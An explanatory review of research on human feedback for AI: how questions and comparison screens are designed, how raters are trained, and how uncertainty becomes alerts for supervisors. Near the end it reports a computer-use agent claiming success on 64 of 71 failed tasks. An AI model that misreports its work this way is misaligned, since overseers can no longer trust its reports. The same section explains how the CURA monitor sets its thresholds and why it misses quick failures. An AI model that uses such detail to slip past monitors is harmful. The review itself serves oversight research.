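*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is assumed equally likely to be right. Volume removal, the standard method at the time, picks the question expected to rule out the most possible goals. It would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart. The paper also proves that two identical options get the best possible score under this method. The method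 had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find that solution.

They proposed choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

$$\text{Information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{goal}}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{goal})\right]$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's goal, averaged over the goals it considers possible. This uncertainty comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. A good question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but the person can give confidently.

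Suppose a robot thinks its owner either wants it to hurry or wants it to be careful, and considers both equally likely. It could ask any of three questions, each with options A and B:

| Question | Chooses A if the goal is speed | Chooses A if the goal is care | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the goal were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical movements | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
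| A fast movement or a careful one | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| A good movement or a clumsy one | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first two questions the same score because the robot predicts a 50-50 split for both. Information gain gives them different scores. It also rejects the third question, which is easy but wouldn't help the robot distinguish the goals.

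If the owner picks A in the second question, the robot's confidence that they want speed rises from 50% to 90%. A similar question would then give only 0.21 bits of information, assuming that any mistakes are independent. Bıyık and colleagues use this decline to decide when the robot should stop asking. They set a minimum information gain for each question, and the robot stops when no remaining question would reach its minimum. If the minimum were 0.3 bits for every question, the robot would ask one question of this kind but not a second.

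The system works with a sample of possible goals. It predicts the answer to each candidate question under each goal, calculates each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest gain. It then uses the answer to update the probabilities of the possible goals and repeats the process. The simulations searched 500,000 randomly generated questions this way.

The formula measures difficulty only by how close the options are in value. It treats a choice between two long videos as easy if one is much better, even if the person has to remember a lot to notice. The cost term could account for this memory load. Bıyık and colleagues tried a cost term that favours pairs differing mainly in one respect, but only with simulated users.

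Letting people say that two options are about equal also helps. Under the settings in these simulations, someone facing two equally good options would say so 46% of the time. Simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when this answer was added.

### Whether people find these questions easier

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method with 15 people in simulations of driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

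People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also had significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of these simulations, they watched the behaviour learned from each set of answers and preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

Volume removal is a weak baseline, however, because it tends to offer people nearly identical options. Simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers with information gain than with randomly chosen questions, and the human study didn't include random questions for comparison. These experiments are good evidence that information gain avoids questions with nearly identical options, but they don't establish that people would find its questions much easier than randomly chosen ones.

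Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, separate choosing a question from helping people answer it. Their method starts with a few demonstrations. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person. The robot identifies the neglected feature, discards what it had inferred about that feature, and then picks comparisons by information gain. It can also tell the teacher which feature it is unsure about.

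Twelve people tested this in a simulated coffee task. The researchers told them what goal the robot should learn, so that the researchers could measure how well it did. Each person tried four versions, which had the corrected starting beliefs, the explanations, both or neither. In each version, they answered ten comparisons about each of two neglected features.

The explanations and the corrected beliefs each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Only the explanations, which told people in a sentence what to look for, lowered workload on the NASA-TLX and made the questions feel easier. The corrected beliefs led to better-targeted questions but had no detectable effect on workload. All four versions used information gain, so the experiment did not test whether information gain itself reduces workload.

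The explanations have drawbacks. One participant liked balancing the features on their own, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature that the robot had named. Participants showed no clear preference among the four versions. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined, because the answers no longer helped the robot weigh that feature against the others. The robot in the human study already had the correct list of neglected features. A robot that had to work out the list might direct people's attention to the wrong features.

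Merker and colleagues also checked whether comparisons are less work than demonstrations. They compared NASA-TLX workload ratings from the versions with explanations to ratings from 12 other people in their earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), who moved a real robot arm by hand to correct its behaviour after hearing what it was unsure about. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Without physical demand, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between clips clearly takes less physical effort, but with only 12 people in each group, this comparison can't rule out a moderate difference in mental effort in either direction.

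## How outputs are laid out for comparison

The standard comparison screen shows two outputs side by side and asks which is better. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks the work behind this one-click answer into steps for a pair of chatbot responses. The rater reads the conversation and both responses, finds the parts that correspond, judges each difference and combines these judgements into a choice. The text stays on screen, but the rater has to remember which passages match, which response did better on each point and how much each point matters. Two responses of ten sentences each contain 100 possible pairs of sentences, and the screen doesn't mark the few worth comparing.

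Video is harder still to compare than text, because raters have to replay a clip to see a moment again instead of glancing back at a sentence. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can, then explained their choices while watching a recording of the session. One person had missed the can bumping the table. Another thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, but changed his priorities after seeing it pick up a fallen can, so his early and late labels followed different standards. Some participants were bored or mentally exhausted, though the labelling took only 15 minutes on average.

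### Pointing out details in robot videos

FARPLS is a comparison screen designed to address these problems. The software first measures 11 features of every video, including collisions, path length, power use and smoothness. Buttons below the videos replay key moments, such as a collision or the moment the robot picks up the can. Charts show each video's most unusual feature, the one furthest from the average in standard deviations. If a robot takes a very long path but is otherwise typical, its chart shows path length.

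The software also chooses the order of the pairs. It groups similar videos into clusters and starts with pairs from clusters the rater hasn't seen, so that the rater sees the range of behaviour before settling on a standard. Later choices depend on how much the two videos differ, how familiar the rater is with that combination of clusters and how much other raters disagreed. About every ten pairs, the software repeats an earlier one. If the rater gives the same answer, it displays a message praising their care. Otherwise, it displays one suggesting a break.

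Lyu and colleagues tested this with 42 people. Half used FARPLS and half used a plain screen with the two videos, a progress bar and pairs in random order. Everyone labelled 105 different pairs and ten repeats.

| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | Yes |
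| Mental challenge (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

The workload result comes from a single question and 21 people per group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

FARPLS made raters more consistent, but the study had no correct answers to compare their labels with. Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair and answers differently the second time only because of random slips. With two possible answers, 79% consistency means a label matches the rater's settled preference about 88% of the time, and 89% consistency means about 94%. The information in each label then rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, a gain of 43%, while the time per label rises by 39%. On these assumptions, raters provide about the same amount of information per hour with either screen.

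Assuming that slips are random may also make FARPLS look better than it is, because some of the extra consistency could come from a shortcut, such as always picking the video with fewer collision buttons. Numbers on a screen can strongly influence choices. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each clip's score in their driving game, without telling people to use it, 75.3% of choices favoured the higher score, compared with 48.6% when no score was shown.

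The order of the pairs could also have raised consistency. The software picked repeats from pairs the rater had already labelled, so early pairs had more chances to come up again. In FARPLS, the early pairs were chosen to be clearly different, which probably made them easier to answer the same way twice. The messages about consistency may also have helped. Lyu and colleagues didn't test these parts separately and suggest doing so in future work.

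It is also unclear how far FARPLS helped people notice things. In interviews, 18 of the 21 people who had used the plain screen said they hadn't considered power use, and 14 said they hadn't considered contact force. Neither is visible in a video, so FARPLS would be adding new information rather than directing attention. Eight people had overlooked the angle between the gripper and the can, which is a better example of a missed detail. When asked whether they might be overlooking something important, both groups gave nearly the same rating, around 4 out of 7. A better test would be to plant visible faults and count how many each group catches.

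### Comparing whole groups of behaviours

FARPLS still asks about one pair at a time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents an interface that lets raters judge several behaviours at once. According to the paper, people had to make more than 700 pairwise comparisons to teach a simulated robot to walk forward, and they could not choose the pairs or see the full range of behaviours.

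The software describes each behaviour as a series of joint angles and positions. It compares these series using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time so that a slow walk and a fast walk with the same movements count as similar. It then merges similar behaviours into small clusters and small clusters into larger ones. A radial chart displays the result as a circular tree, where the rater can select a single behaviour, a small cluster or a whole branch.

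A second view plays the videos in the two selected groups. The rater can remove a video or move it to the other group, then says which group is closer to the behaviour they want. Coloured lines on the chart mark comparisons the rater has already made, and grey lines mark suggested new ones, which the rater can ignore.

The researchers compared this method with standard pairwise comparison. In a simulation study of six robotics tasks, agents trained with groupwise comparison earned 69.34% higher returns (total reward). In an evaluation with experts, the interface collected 86.7% more preferences. The higher returns are direct evidence of better trained behaviour, which neither FARPLS nor DxHF has. But because they come from a simulation, they are weaker evidence of what people would achieve with the chart when tired or in a hurry.

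The number of preferences collected can also exaggerate the gain. In CLRVis, an earlier system for comparing groups, one choice between a group of five and a group of four becomes 20 pairwise preferences. If the rater overlooks one bad behaviour in the preferred group of five, that oversight may make four of the 20 preferences wrong. The newer interface builds its training data differently, but one choice still covers several behaviours, so 86.7% more preferences don't necessarily provide 86.7% more information.

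The researchers argue that comparing groups lowers raters' workload because each choice gives more feedback. They cite CLRVis, although they note that real users hadn't evaluated its method. Fewer choices don't necessarily mean less work, since comparing two groups of five can mean watching ten videos. Raters save effort if the behaviours in each group are similar enough that they only need to watch one or two. But the software judges similarity by how the robot moves, so it could group a robot carrying a full cup with one that walks the same way but spills it. A rater who watches only one of them would miss the difference.

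### Splitting responses into claims

In DxHF, the rater sees two chatbot responses as usual and can press a button to break them down. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then splits each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing.

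Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the less relevant claims appear in paler grey. The software then draws links between similar claims in the two responses and labels each link with a keyword. Pointing at a keyword highlights the linked claims and the passages they came from. The rater no longer has to find and remember the matches, but still has to decide which differences matter.

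Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 native English speakers recruited online. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain screen, with the order balanced. The ten pairs of responses came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain screen, a statistically significant difference. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. The researchers didn't use a workload questionnaire, but some participants commented that DxHF saved them work they would otherwise have done in their heads, while others found it distracting for simple questions.

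A gain of 4.7 percentage points is one extra agreement in about 21 comparisons, but even a small gain matters when labels are this close to chance, because each one carries so little information. If the dataset's labels are right, the information per label doubles from about 0.04 to 0.08 bits. That would make up for the extra time if a comparison on the plain screen takes more than about 18 seconds, which it probably does because every response had at least five sentences.

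However, the dataset's labels may be wrong, because they came from crowdworkers who used an ordinary two-response screen and could have made the same oversights that DxHF is meant to prevent. A rater who spotted an error the original crowdworker had missed would count as wrong. Shi and colleagues themselves describe their participants' answers as closer to the consensus view. Agreement with the labels is still better evidence of correctness than FARPLS has, because it compares raters with other people rather than with their own earlier answers. But the study used only ten pairs of responses, and another ten could give a different result.

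The researchers also excluded people who spent less than ten seconds on a response. This is a common way to remove careless participants, but one of their aims was to help people who rush as well as people who take care. They don't report how many people they excluded or how accurate those people were with each interface. In ordinary data collection, some rushed answers would reach the reward model. We can't tell from this study whether DxHF would improve those answers, and people in a hurry might not press the button.

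A smaller experiment tested which parts of DxHF helped. Thirty-six people each made three comparisons with the full version, three without the links and three without the shading for relevance. They agreed with the dataset 66.7%, 65.7% and 63.0% of the time, respectively. With 108 comparisons per version, that is one fewer agreement without the links and four fewer without the shading. People rated the full version as the most useful, but the experiment is too small to show that either feature improves accuracy.

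Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of whole responses or of their separate claims, and software then made noisy choices between responses based on the scores. Splitting responses into claims helped most when the choices were noisiest. This seems to support using DxHF with uncertain raters, but the result may come from how the claim scores were combined. The formula in the paper adds them up, although the text describes an average. If the software also added them, splitting a response would make the choices less noisy simply because the totals would be further apart. Suppose two responses score 0.8 and 0.7 as wholes, and the simulated rater's reliability, β, is 2. The rater picks the better one 55% of the time. If each response contains ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 7, and the rater picks the better one 88% of the time.

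### What a list of claims can hide

Some faults in a response don't show up in any single claim. The response might give accurate advice in a cold tone to someone who is grieving, contradict itself, or put the steps of a repair in the wrong order. Shi and colleagues say DxHF isn't well suited to judging coherence, tone or style. One of their participants warned that analysing the claims without also reading the whole text could be misleading.

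One example given to GPT-4o shows how this happens. The original sentence begins with "That's why" and says that a driver needs to pay attention. The resulting claim omits "That's why", so a rater looking at the list can't tell that it was the conclusion of an argument or judge whether the argument was sound.

The shading could also hide faults. A false or dangerous aside may have little to do with the user's question, so the software would fade text that the rater ought to notice. Every rater who saw that pair would make the same mistake, so collecting more labels wouldn't correct it.

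DxHF partly protects against these problems by keeping the full responses on screen and listing the claims in their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance. But the study asked only which response was more helpful, so it can't show whether people missed more faults of tone or structure. Researchers could test this by giving raters pairs in which both responses make the same claims but one is rude or badly organised. If raters chose the better response less often with DxHF than with the plain screen, the claims would be drawing attention away from the responses as a whole. Asking for an overall judgement before revealing the claims might help, though it would take longer.

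### Training raters to follow a preference model

Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a model on the labels they collected, so they couldn't show that better labels led to better behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did train reward models on people's answers. They trained the raters and left the layout of the clips unchanged. Such training is part of the interface in the sense that it changes how people read what is on the screen.

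The researchers taught raters two preference models, which are rules for how a person's values turn into choices. One rule favours the clip with the higher score so far, called its partial return. The other favours the clip with less regret, meaning that its decisions come closer to the best possible ones. In a game without chance events, raters can apply the regret rule by adding the score so far to the most the driver could still earn, which gives the best final score still possible.

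Suppose two clips from the driving game start in the same place and last three moves. In clip A, the driver collects two coins but moves away from the goal, scoring −1, and can still earn at most 43 more, for a best possible final score of 42. In clip B, the driver heads straight for the goal, scoring −3, and can still earn at most 47 more, for a best possible final score of 44. Clip A is therefore better by score so far, but clip B is better by best possible final score. The training aims to get raters to use whichever of these measures the software assumes.

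In training, participants learned the game, calculated the relevant score for practice clips and labelled six pairs in their own way. They then saw a worked example, labelled six more pairs with feedback, read a warning about how not to choose, and labelled a final six with feedback. After training, they labelled 50 new pairs without help. Ten people learned each rule, and ten others learned only the game.

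In a follow-up, new participants had the same training in the driving game but labelled clips from a space game with different rewards. The table shows how often people's choices followed each rule:

| Rule | Game they labelled | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score so far | Driving | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Higher best possible final score | Driving | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Higher score so far | Space | 60.0% | 86.3% |
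| Higher best possible final score | Space | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training worked for both rules in the driving game, but only the simpler rule carried over to the space game. In the driving game, the researchers removed 19 of the 49 participants for poor understanding or inattention. They removed nine of 19 from the untrained group and nine of 19 from the group that learned the score-so-far rule, but only one of 11 from the other trained group. The groups that remained may therefore have differed in more than their training.

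Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the transfer failed because people were tired from learning to calculate the best possible final score and then learning a second game. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people who learned this rule rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those who learned the simpler rule. They also rated their ability to work out the relevant score lower, 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant, and neither appeared in the experiment that used only the driving game.

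This evidence is consistent with fatigue but doesn't establish it. A rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and each average comes from ten people. The lower rating for ability could mean that working out the best route in an unfamiliar game is hard even for someone who is rested. There was also little room for improvement, because untrained people already followed the rule 72.9% of the time. To separate these explanations, researchers could check whether people followed the rule less as the session went on, or let them rest for a day between games.

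Better agreement with a rule didn't always produce a better reward model. The researchers measured how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving or flying. Training people helped in three of the four cases, including the one where their choices hadn't detectably changed. But in the driving game, training them to use the score so far made the results worse, although the paper concludes that all the training improved them.

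The researchers trace this failure to the choice of clips. If two clips have the same number of moves, adding a point to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so comparing them can't show whether the extra point belongs in the reward. Yet the extra point could change what an agent does, because an agent that earns points for moving may prefer to drive around forever. Clips that reach the goal early help show whether the point belongs. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons using such clips.

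### Whether training replaces people's preferences

One objection to this method is that a trained rater may be following the rule instead of reporting their own preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. On this view, teaching a rule is like agreeing on what the points of a rating scale mean. Without a shared rule, the software has to infer which meaning of "better" each rater used.

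The experiments can't fully answer the objection, because the researchers told participants how many points everything was worth. Participants didn't need to consult their own values, and the researchers could check whether the answers led back to a known goal. The method is therefore a reasonable fit when an organisation has already decided what it wants and needs raters to apply it, but it is harder to defend when the purpose is to find out what people want.

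Some details strengthen the objection. After the training, people were asked which path had the highest score so far, or the highest best possible final score, instead of which path they preferred. Both are arithmetic questions. People who learned the score-so-far rule in the driving game rated how often they agreed with it at only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the other rule. They still followed it about three-quarters of the time, so some of their labels probably went against their own judgement, and a reward model trained on those labels could not detect this.

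Changing only the question is a milder approach, because raters still give their own opinion. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with the score-so-far rule from 54.8% to 65.2%. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly shifted answers towards a different one, so designers should test a new wording before relying on it.

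A fairer test of training would use a task where people have their own preferences, such as how a robot should tidy their kitchen. Researchers could build one robot from the answers people give before training and another from the answers they give afterward, then ask the same people which robot they would rather keep, without telling them which is which. If they chose the second robot, the training would have helped them express what they wanted, but if they chose the first, it would have made their labels more orderly and less faithful to their preferences.

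## Turning model uncertainty into an alert

To turn uncertainty into an alert, the software scores the uncertainty of each answer or action and notifies the supervisor if the score passes a threshold. The alert won't help much if good and bad work get similar scores, or if the threshold is too high or too low.

### Where the score comes from

Many AI models assign a probability to each possible output. Entropy, which Bıyık and colleagues used to choose a robot's questions, measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities:

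$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) applied entropy to AI models choosing among 24 puzzle pieces. If a model puts all the probability on one piece, the entropy is 0. An even split between two pieces gives 0.69 nats, and an even split among all 24 gives 3.18.

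Word-by-word probabilities can mislead when there are many ways to say the same thing, since a model may give the same date every time but word the sentence differently. Developers can avoid this by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. If seven of ten answers give one date and three give another, the entropy over the two groups is 0.61 nats. This also works when a model's developer doesn't release its probabilities, but ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one.

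Another option is to compare separately trained models. Christiano and colleagues did this by sending people the pairs on which their reward models disagreed. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to be right. The probability it states can differ from how confident its ordinary answers sound. Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument that RLHF encourages overconfident answers by penalising expressions of uncertainty, so a model might sound certain but, when asked, give only a 55% chance of being right.

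### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 53 of 100 questions correctly. If it states 53% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 47 answers are wrong. Another AI might state 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. It is badly overconfident, but an alert threshold between 98% and 99% would flag every mistake.

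Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

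Poelitz and colleagues calculated both for 554 puzzle moves by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that picked the right piece 53.4% of the time:

| Confidence score | Average confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen piece | 97.3% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 54.7% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

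Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here 16.5, before turning them into probabilities. It removed almost all the overconfidence without making the score any better at picking out mistakes. The small differences in AUROC could all be due to chance. A designer who reported only the improved calibration could give the impression that the alerts had improved too.

### Where to put the threshold

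Signal detection theory describes the choice of an alert threshold. The uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. Catching more errors with fewer false alarms requires a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a designer can't use it to choose one.

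One way to set the threshold is to alert the supervisor when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check takes one minute and an error would take an hour to fix, the threshold is 1/60, or about 1.7%. The calculation needs a calibrated probability, so calibration matters even when the supervisor never sees the number.

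Another way is to decide how many false alarms people can tolerate and then catch as many errors as possible within that limit. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this with a system that uses sound to warn of hidden road hazards. Its false-alarm limits of 1%, 2% and 5% apply to short windows of time, so even the 1% limit led to 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, and the other two led to 107 and 262. These hourly figures are rough because the test had only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, so 58 an hour means about six actual alarms. Converting to hourly rates is still useful because it shows how often a driver or overseer would face a false alarm.

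### Why a better AI makes the same alarm less credible

Even a fairly good alarm can be wrong most of the time if errors are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of errors and also fires on 10% of correct steps. Over 1,000 steps, it would perform like this:

| Steps that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7.5% |

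The alarm is the same in both rows, but the AI has improved. Alerts fall only from 135 to 107, so the supervisor does nearly as much checking to find a fifth as many errors. A supervisor who dismissed every alert would be right 92.5% of the time, so dismissing them is an easy habit to learn.

To keep alerts right 30% of the time after this improvement, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.9%. They might have to cut it further, since the errors that remain in a better AI may be harder to detect. An alarm therefore needs retuning when the AI improves.

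### How people respond to false alarms

People may stop heeding a warning after too many false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this by asking people to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate.

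Hospital alarms show a similar pattern. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default alarm thresholds and another 15 with thresholds adjusted to the patient's condition. The adjusted thresholds produced fewer alarms and a higher response rate. The providers may have trusted these alarms more, or had more time to answer each one.

False alarms don't always do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that people looking for faults in images rarely accepted an AI's false alarm, and that highlighting the suspected fault didn't make them more likely to. The researchers think this was because people could tell at a glance whether the highlighted spot contained a fault. A false alarm about a subtle legal error in a contract would take longer to dismiss and might persuade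 the reader that a sound clause was faulty. Designers can reduce the harm from false alarms by showing the evidence needed to check them.

Missed events can also be harmful. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied people who responded to alerts while doing another task. They concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because systems that missed events seemed to hurt performance. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task.

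A graded alarm can keep a low threshold without presenting every alert as equally serious. Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe likelihood alarms as having three or more stages, each for a different probability that something is wrong. Suppose the alarm in the table above labels its strongest alerts "likely" and the rest "possible". If the "likely" alerts catch half the errors and fire on 1% of correct steps, they are right about 72% of the time when 5% of steps are wrong. The "possible" alerts are right about 15% of the time. The supervisor can now deal with the "likely" alerts first, instead of having 135 alerts that all have the same 30% chance of being right.

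The evidence for graded alerts is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study in which distracted drivers trusted graded alerts more than single-stage ones and responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two ordinary alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high one. People and machine together distinguished real events from false ones better with the four-stage or high-threshold alarm than with the low-threshold alarm, but the three-stage alarm brought no such improvement.

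The high-threshold alarm also led to the fewest missed events overall, even though the alarm itself missed more. People may have taken its rarer warnings more seriously, or looked for problems themselves when it gave none. This seems to conflict with Wickens and Colcombe's advice, but the best threshold probably depends on whether people can spot an event without the alarm, since an overseer who sees only what the software flags can't catch what it misses.

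### When an AI hedges about its own moves

Poelitz and colleagues tested every step from an AI's uncertainty to a person's decision. In their puzzle task, a person sees a pattern of four pieces and describes each piece to an AI, which has to find it among 24. A description like "the pink spiral" may fit two of them. The person can't see the AI's board, and the AI's reply often just repeats the description, so a mistake is hard to notice.

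The researchers replayed recorded turns with three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model to assign a probability to every piece. Vaguer instructions lowered accuracy and raised entropy, as expected. For GPT-4.1, each step towards a vaguer instruction reduced accuracy by about 21 percentage points and added 0.31 nats of entropy.

Adding look-alike pieces to the board also lowered accuracy by 12 to 25 points per step, but entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats. The models often moved most of the probability to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. An alert based on entropy would therefore miss many of these mistakes, which a person couldn't have foreseen because they never see the look-alikes.

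Entropy was also poor at identifying wrong moves on the original instructions, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66 when the models saw the board as an image. Across image and text versions of the board, a rule that flagged moves with above-median entropy caught 57% to 68% of wrong moves but also flagged 41% to 48% of correct ones. Flagging half the moves at random would flag about 50% of both. For GPT-4.1 with images, 53% of the flagged moves were wrong, compared with 47% of all its moves.

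The models seldom asked for clarification. With images, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least somewhat well placed, since it asked on 22.3% of the turns where the AI in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece and on 11.1% of those where that AI had been right.

To find out how people respond to an AI's hedges, the researchers showed recorded turns to 210 people in the UK. Each participant saw one of five versions and played the person giving instructions. They could accept each move, ask the AI to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen correctly on only about 36% of these turns.

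| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The description, plus hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The description, plus hedges based on entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

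With the original message, people couldn't tell correct moves from wrong ones. Describing the piece helped considerably, even without any estimate of uncertainty. Hedges helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to place them on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. People then did about as well as those who could see the board. No real system could place its hedges this way, so the result shows what hedges could achieve with perfect targeting.

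The entropy-based hedges, a realistic version, made people less likely to accept a move, whether it was correct or wrong. The AI hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. On the correct moves it hedged, acceptance fell from 87% with the description alone to 49% with the hedge. On wrong moves without a hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people found the lack of a hedge reassuring. None of the tested differences between these hedges and the plain description was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the hedges did harm, but it gives little reason to expect a benefit.

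It was also a hard test for the hedges. On the turns people saw, the AI's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. And because most moves were wrong, general suspicion did little harm. On these turns, people would make the right decision about 56% of the time with the description alone and 54% with the entropy-based hedges. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted moves at the same rates, these figures would be 75% and 59%. People would probably trust a better AI more, but the calculation shows why poorly targeted hedges do more harm as accuracy improves.

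Participants' choices didn't affect what happened next in the recordings, so the study can't show whether people would learn to ignore the hedges over a long session, or whether their questions would have led the AI to the right piece.

### What CURA certifies about its alarms

An AI agent that uses a computer can take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran one on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. It failed 71 tasks but claimed success on 64 of them, so its own reports were a poor guide to when it needed help. The probabilities of its individual words didn't help identify failures either, beyond reflecting that failed runs tend to be longer.

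Their monitor, CURA (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents), tracks the agent's behaviour instead. At each step it combines six signals, such as the amount of text the agent produces, phrases like "not working", and how much the screen changes. It turns these into a risk score, *S*, and keeps a running total, *W*:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The total rises over a series of unusual steps and falls back towards zero over ordinary ones. With the threshold at about 17, a score of 1.5 at every step would set off the alarm after 17 steps. A run that ended after ten steps would need an average score of at least 2.2 to set it off, which helps explain why the monitor misses quick failures.

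The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, where any alarm is false. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it in stages. At each stage they counted how many runs set off the alarm and used a statistical test to check whether the true false-alarm rate could still be above the chosen limit. They kept the last threshold that passed. With a limit of 10%, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of picking a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%. This needs at least 29 successful runs, even if none of them sets off the alarm, because a smaller number could have more than a 5% chance of passing by luck. A limit of 1% would need at least 299.

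The limit applies to a whole run, so it is much stricter than the same limit on each step. If an alarm fired independently on 10% of correct steps, it would go off at least once in 88% of 20-step runs with no errors.

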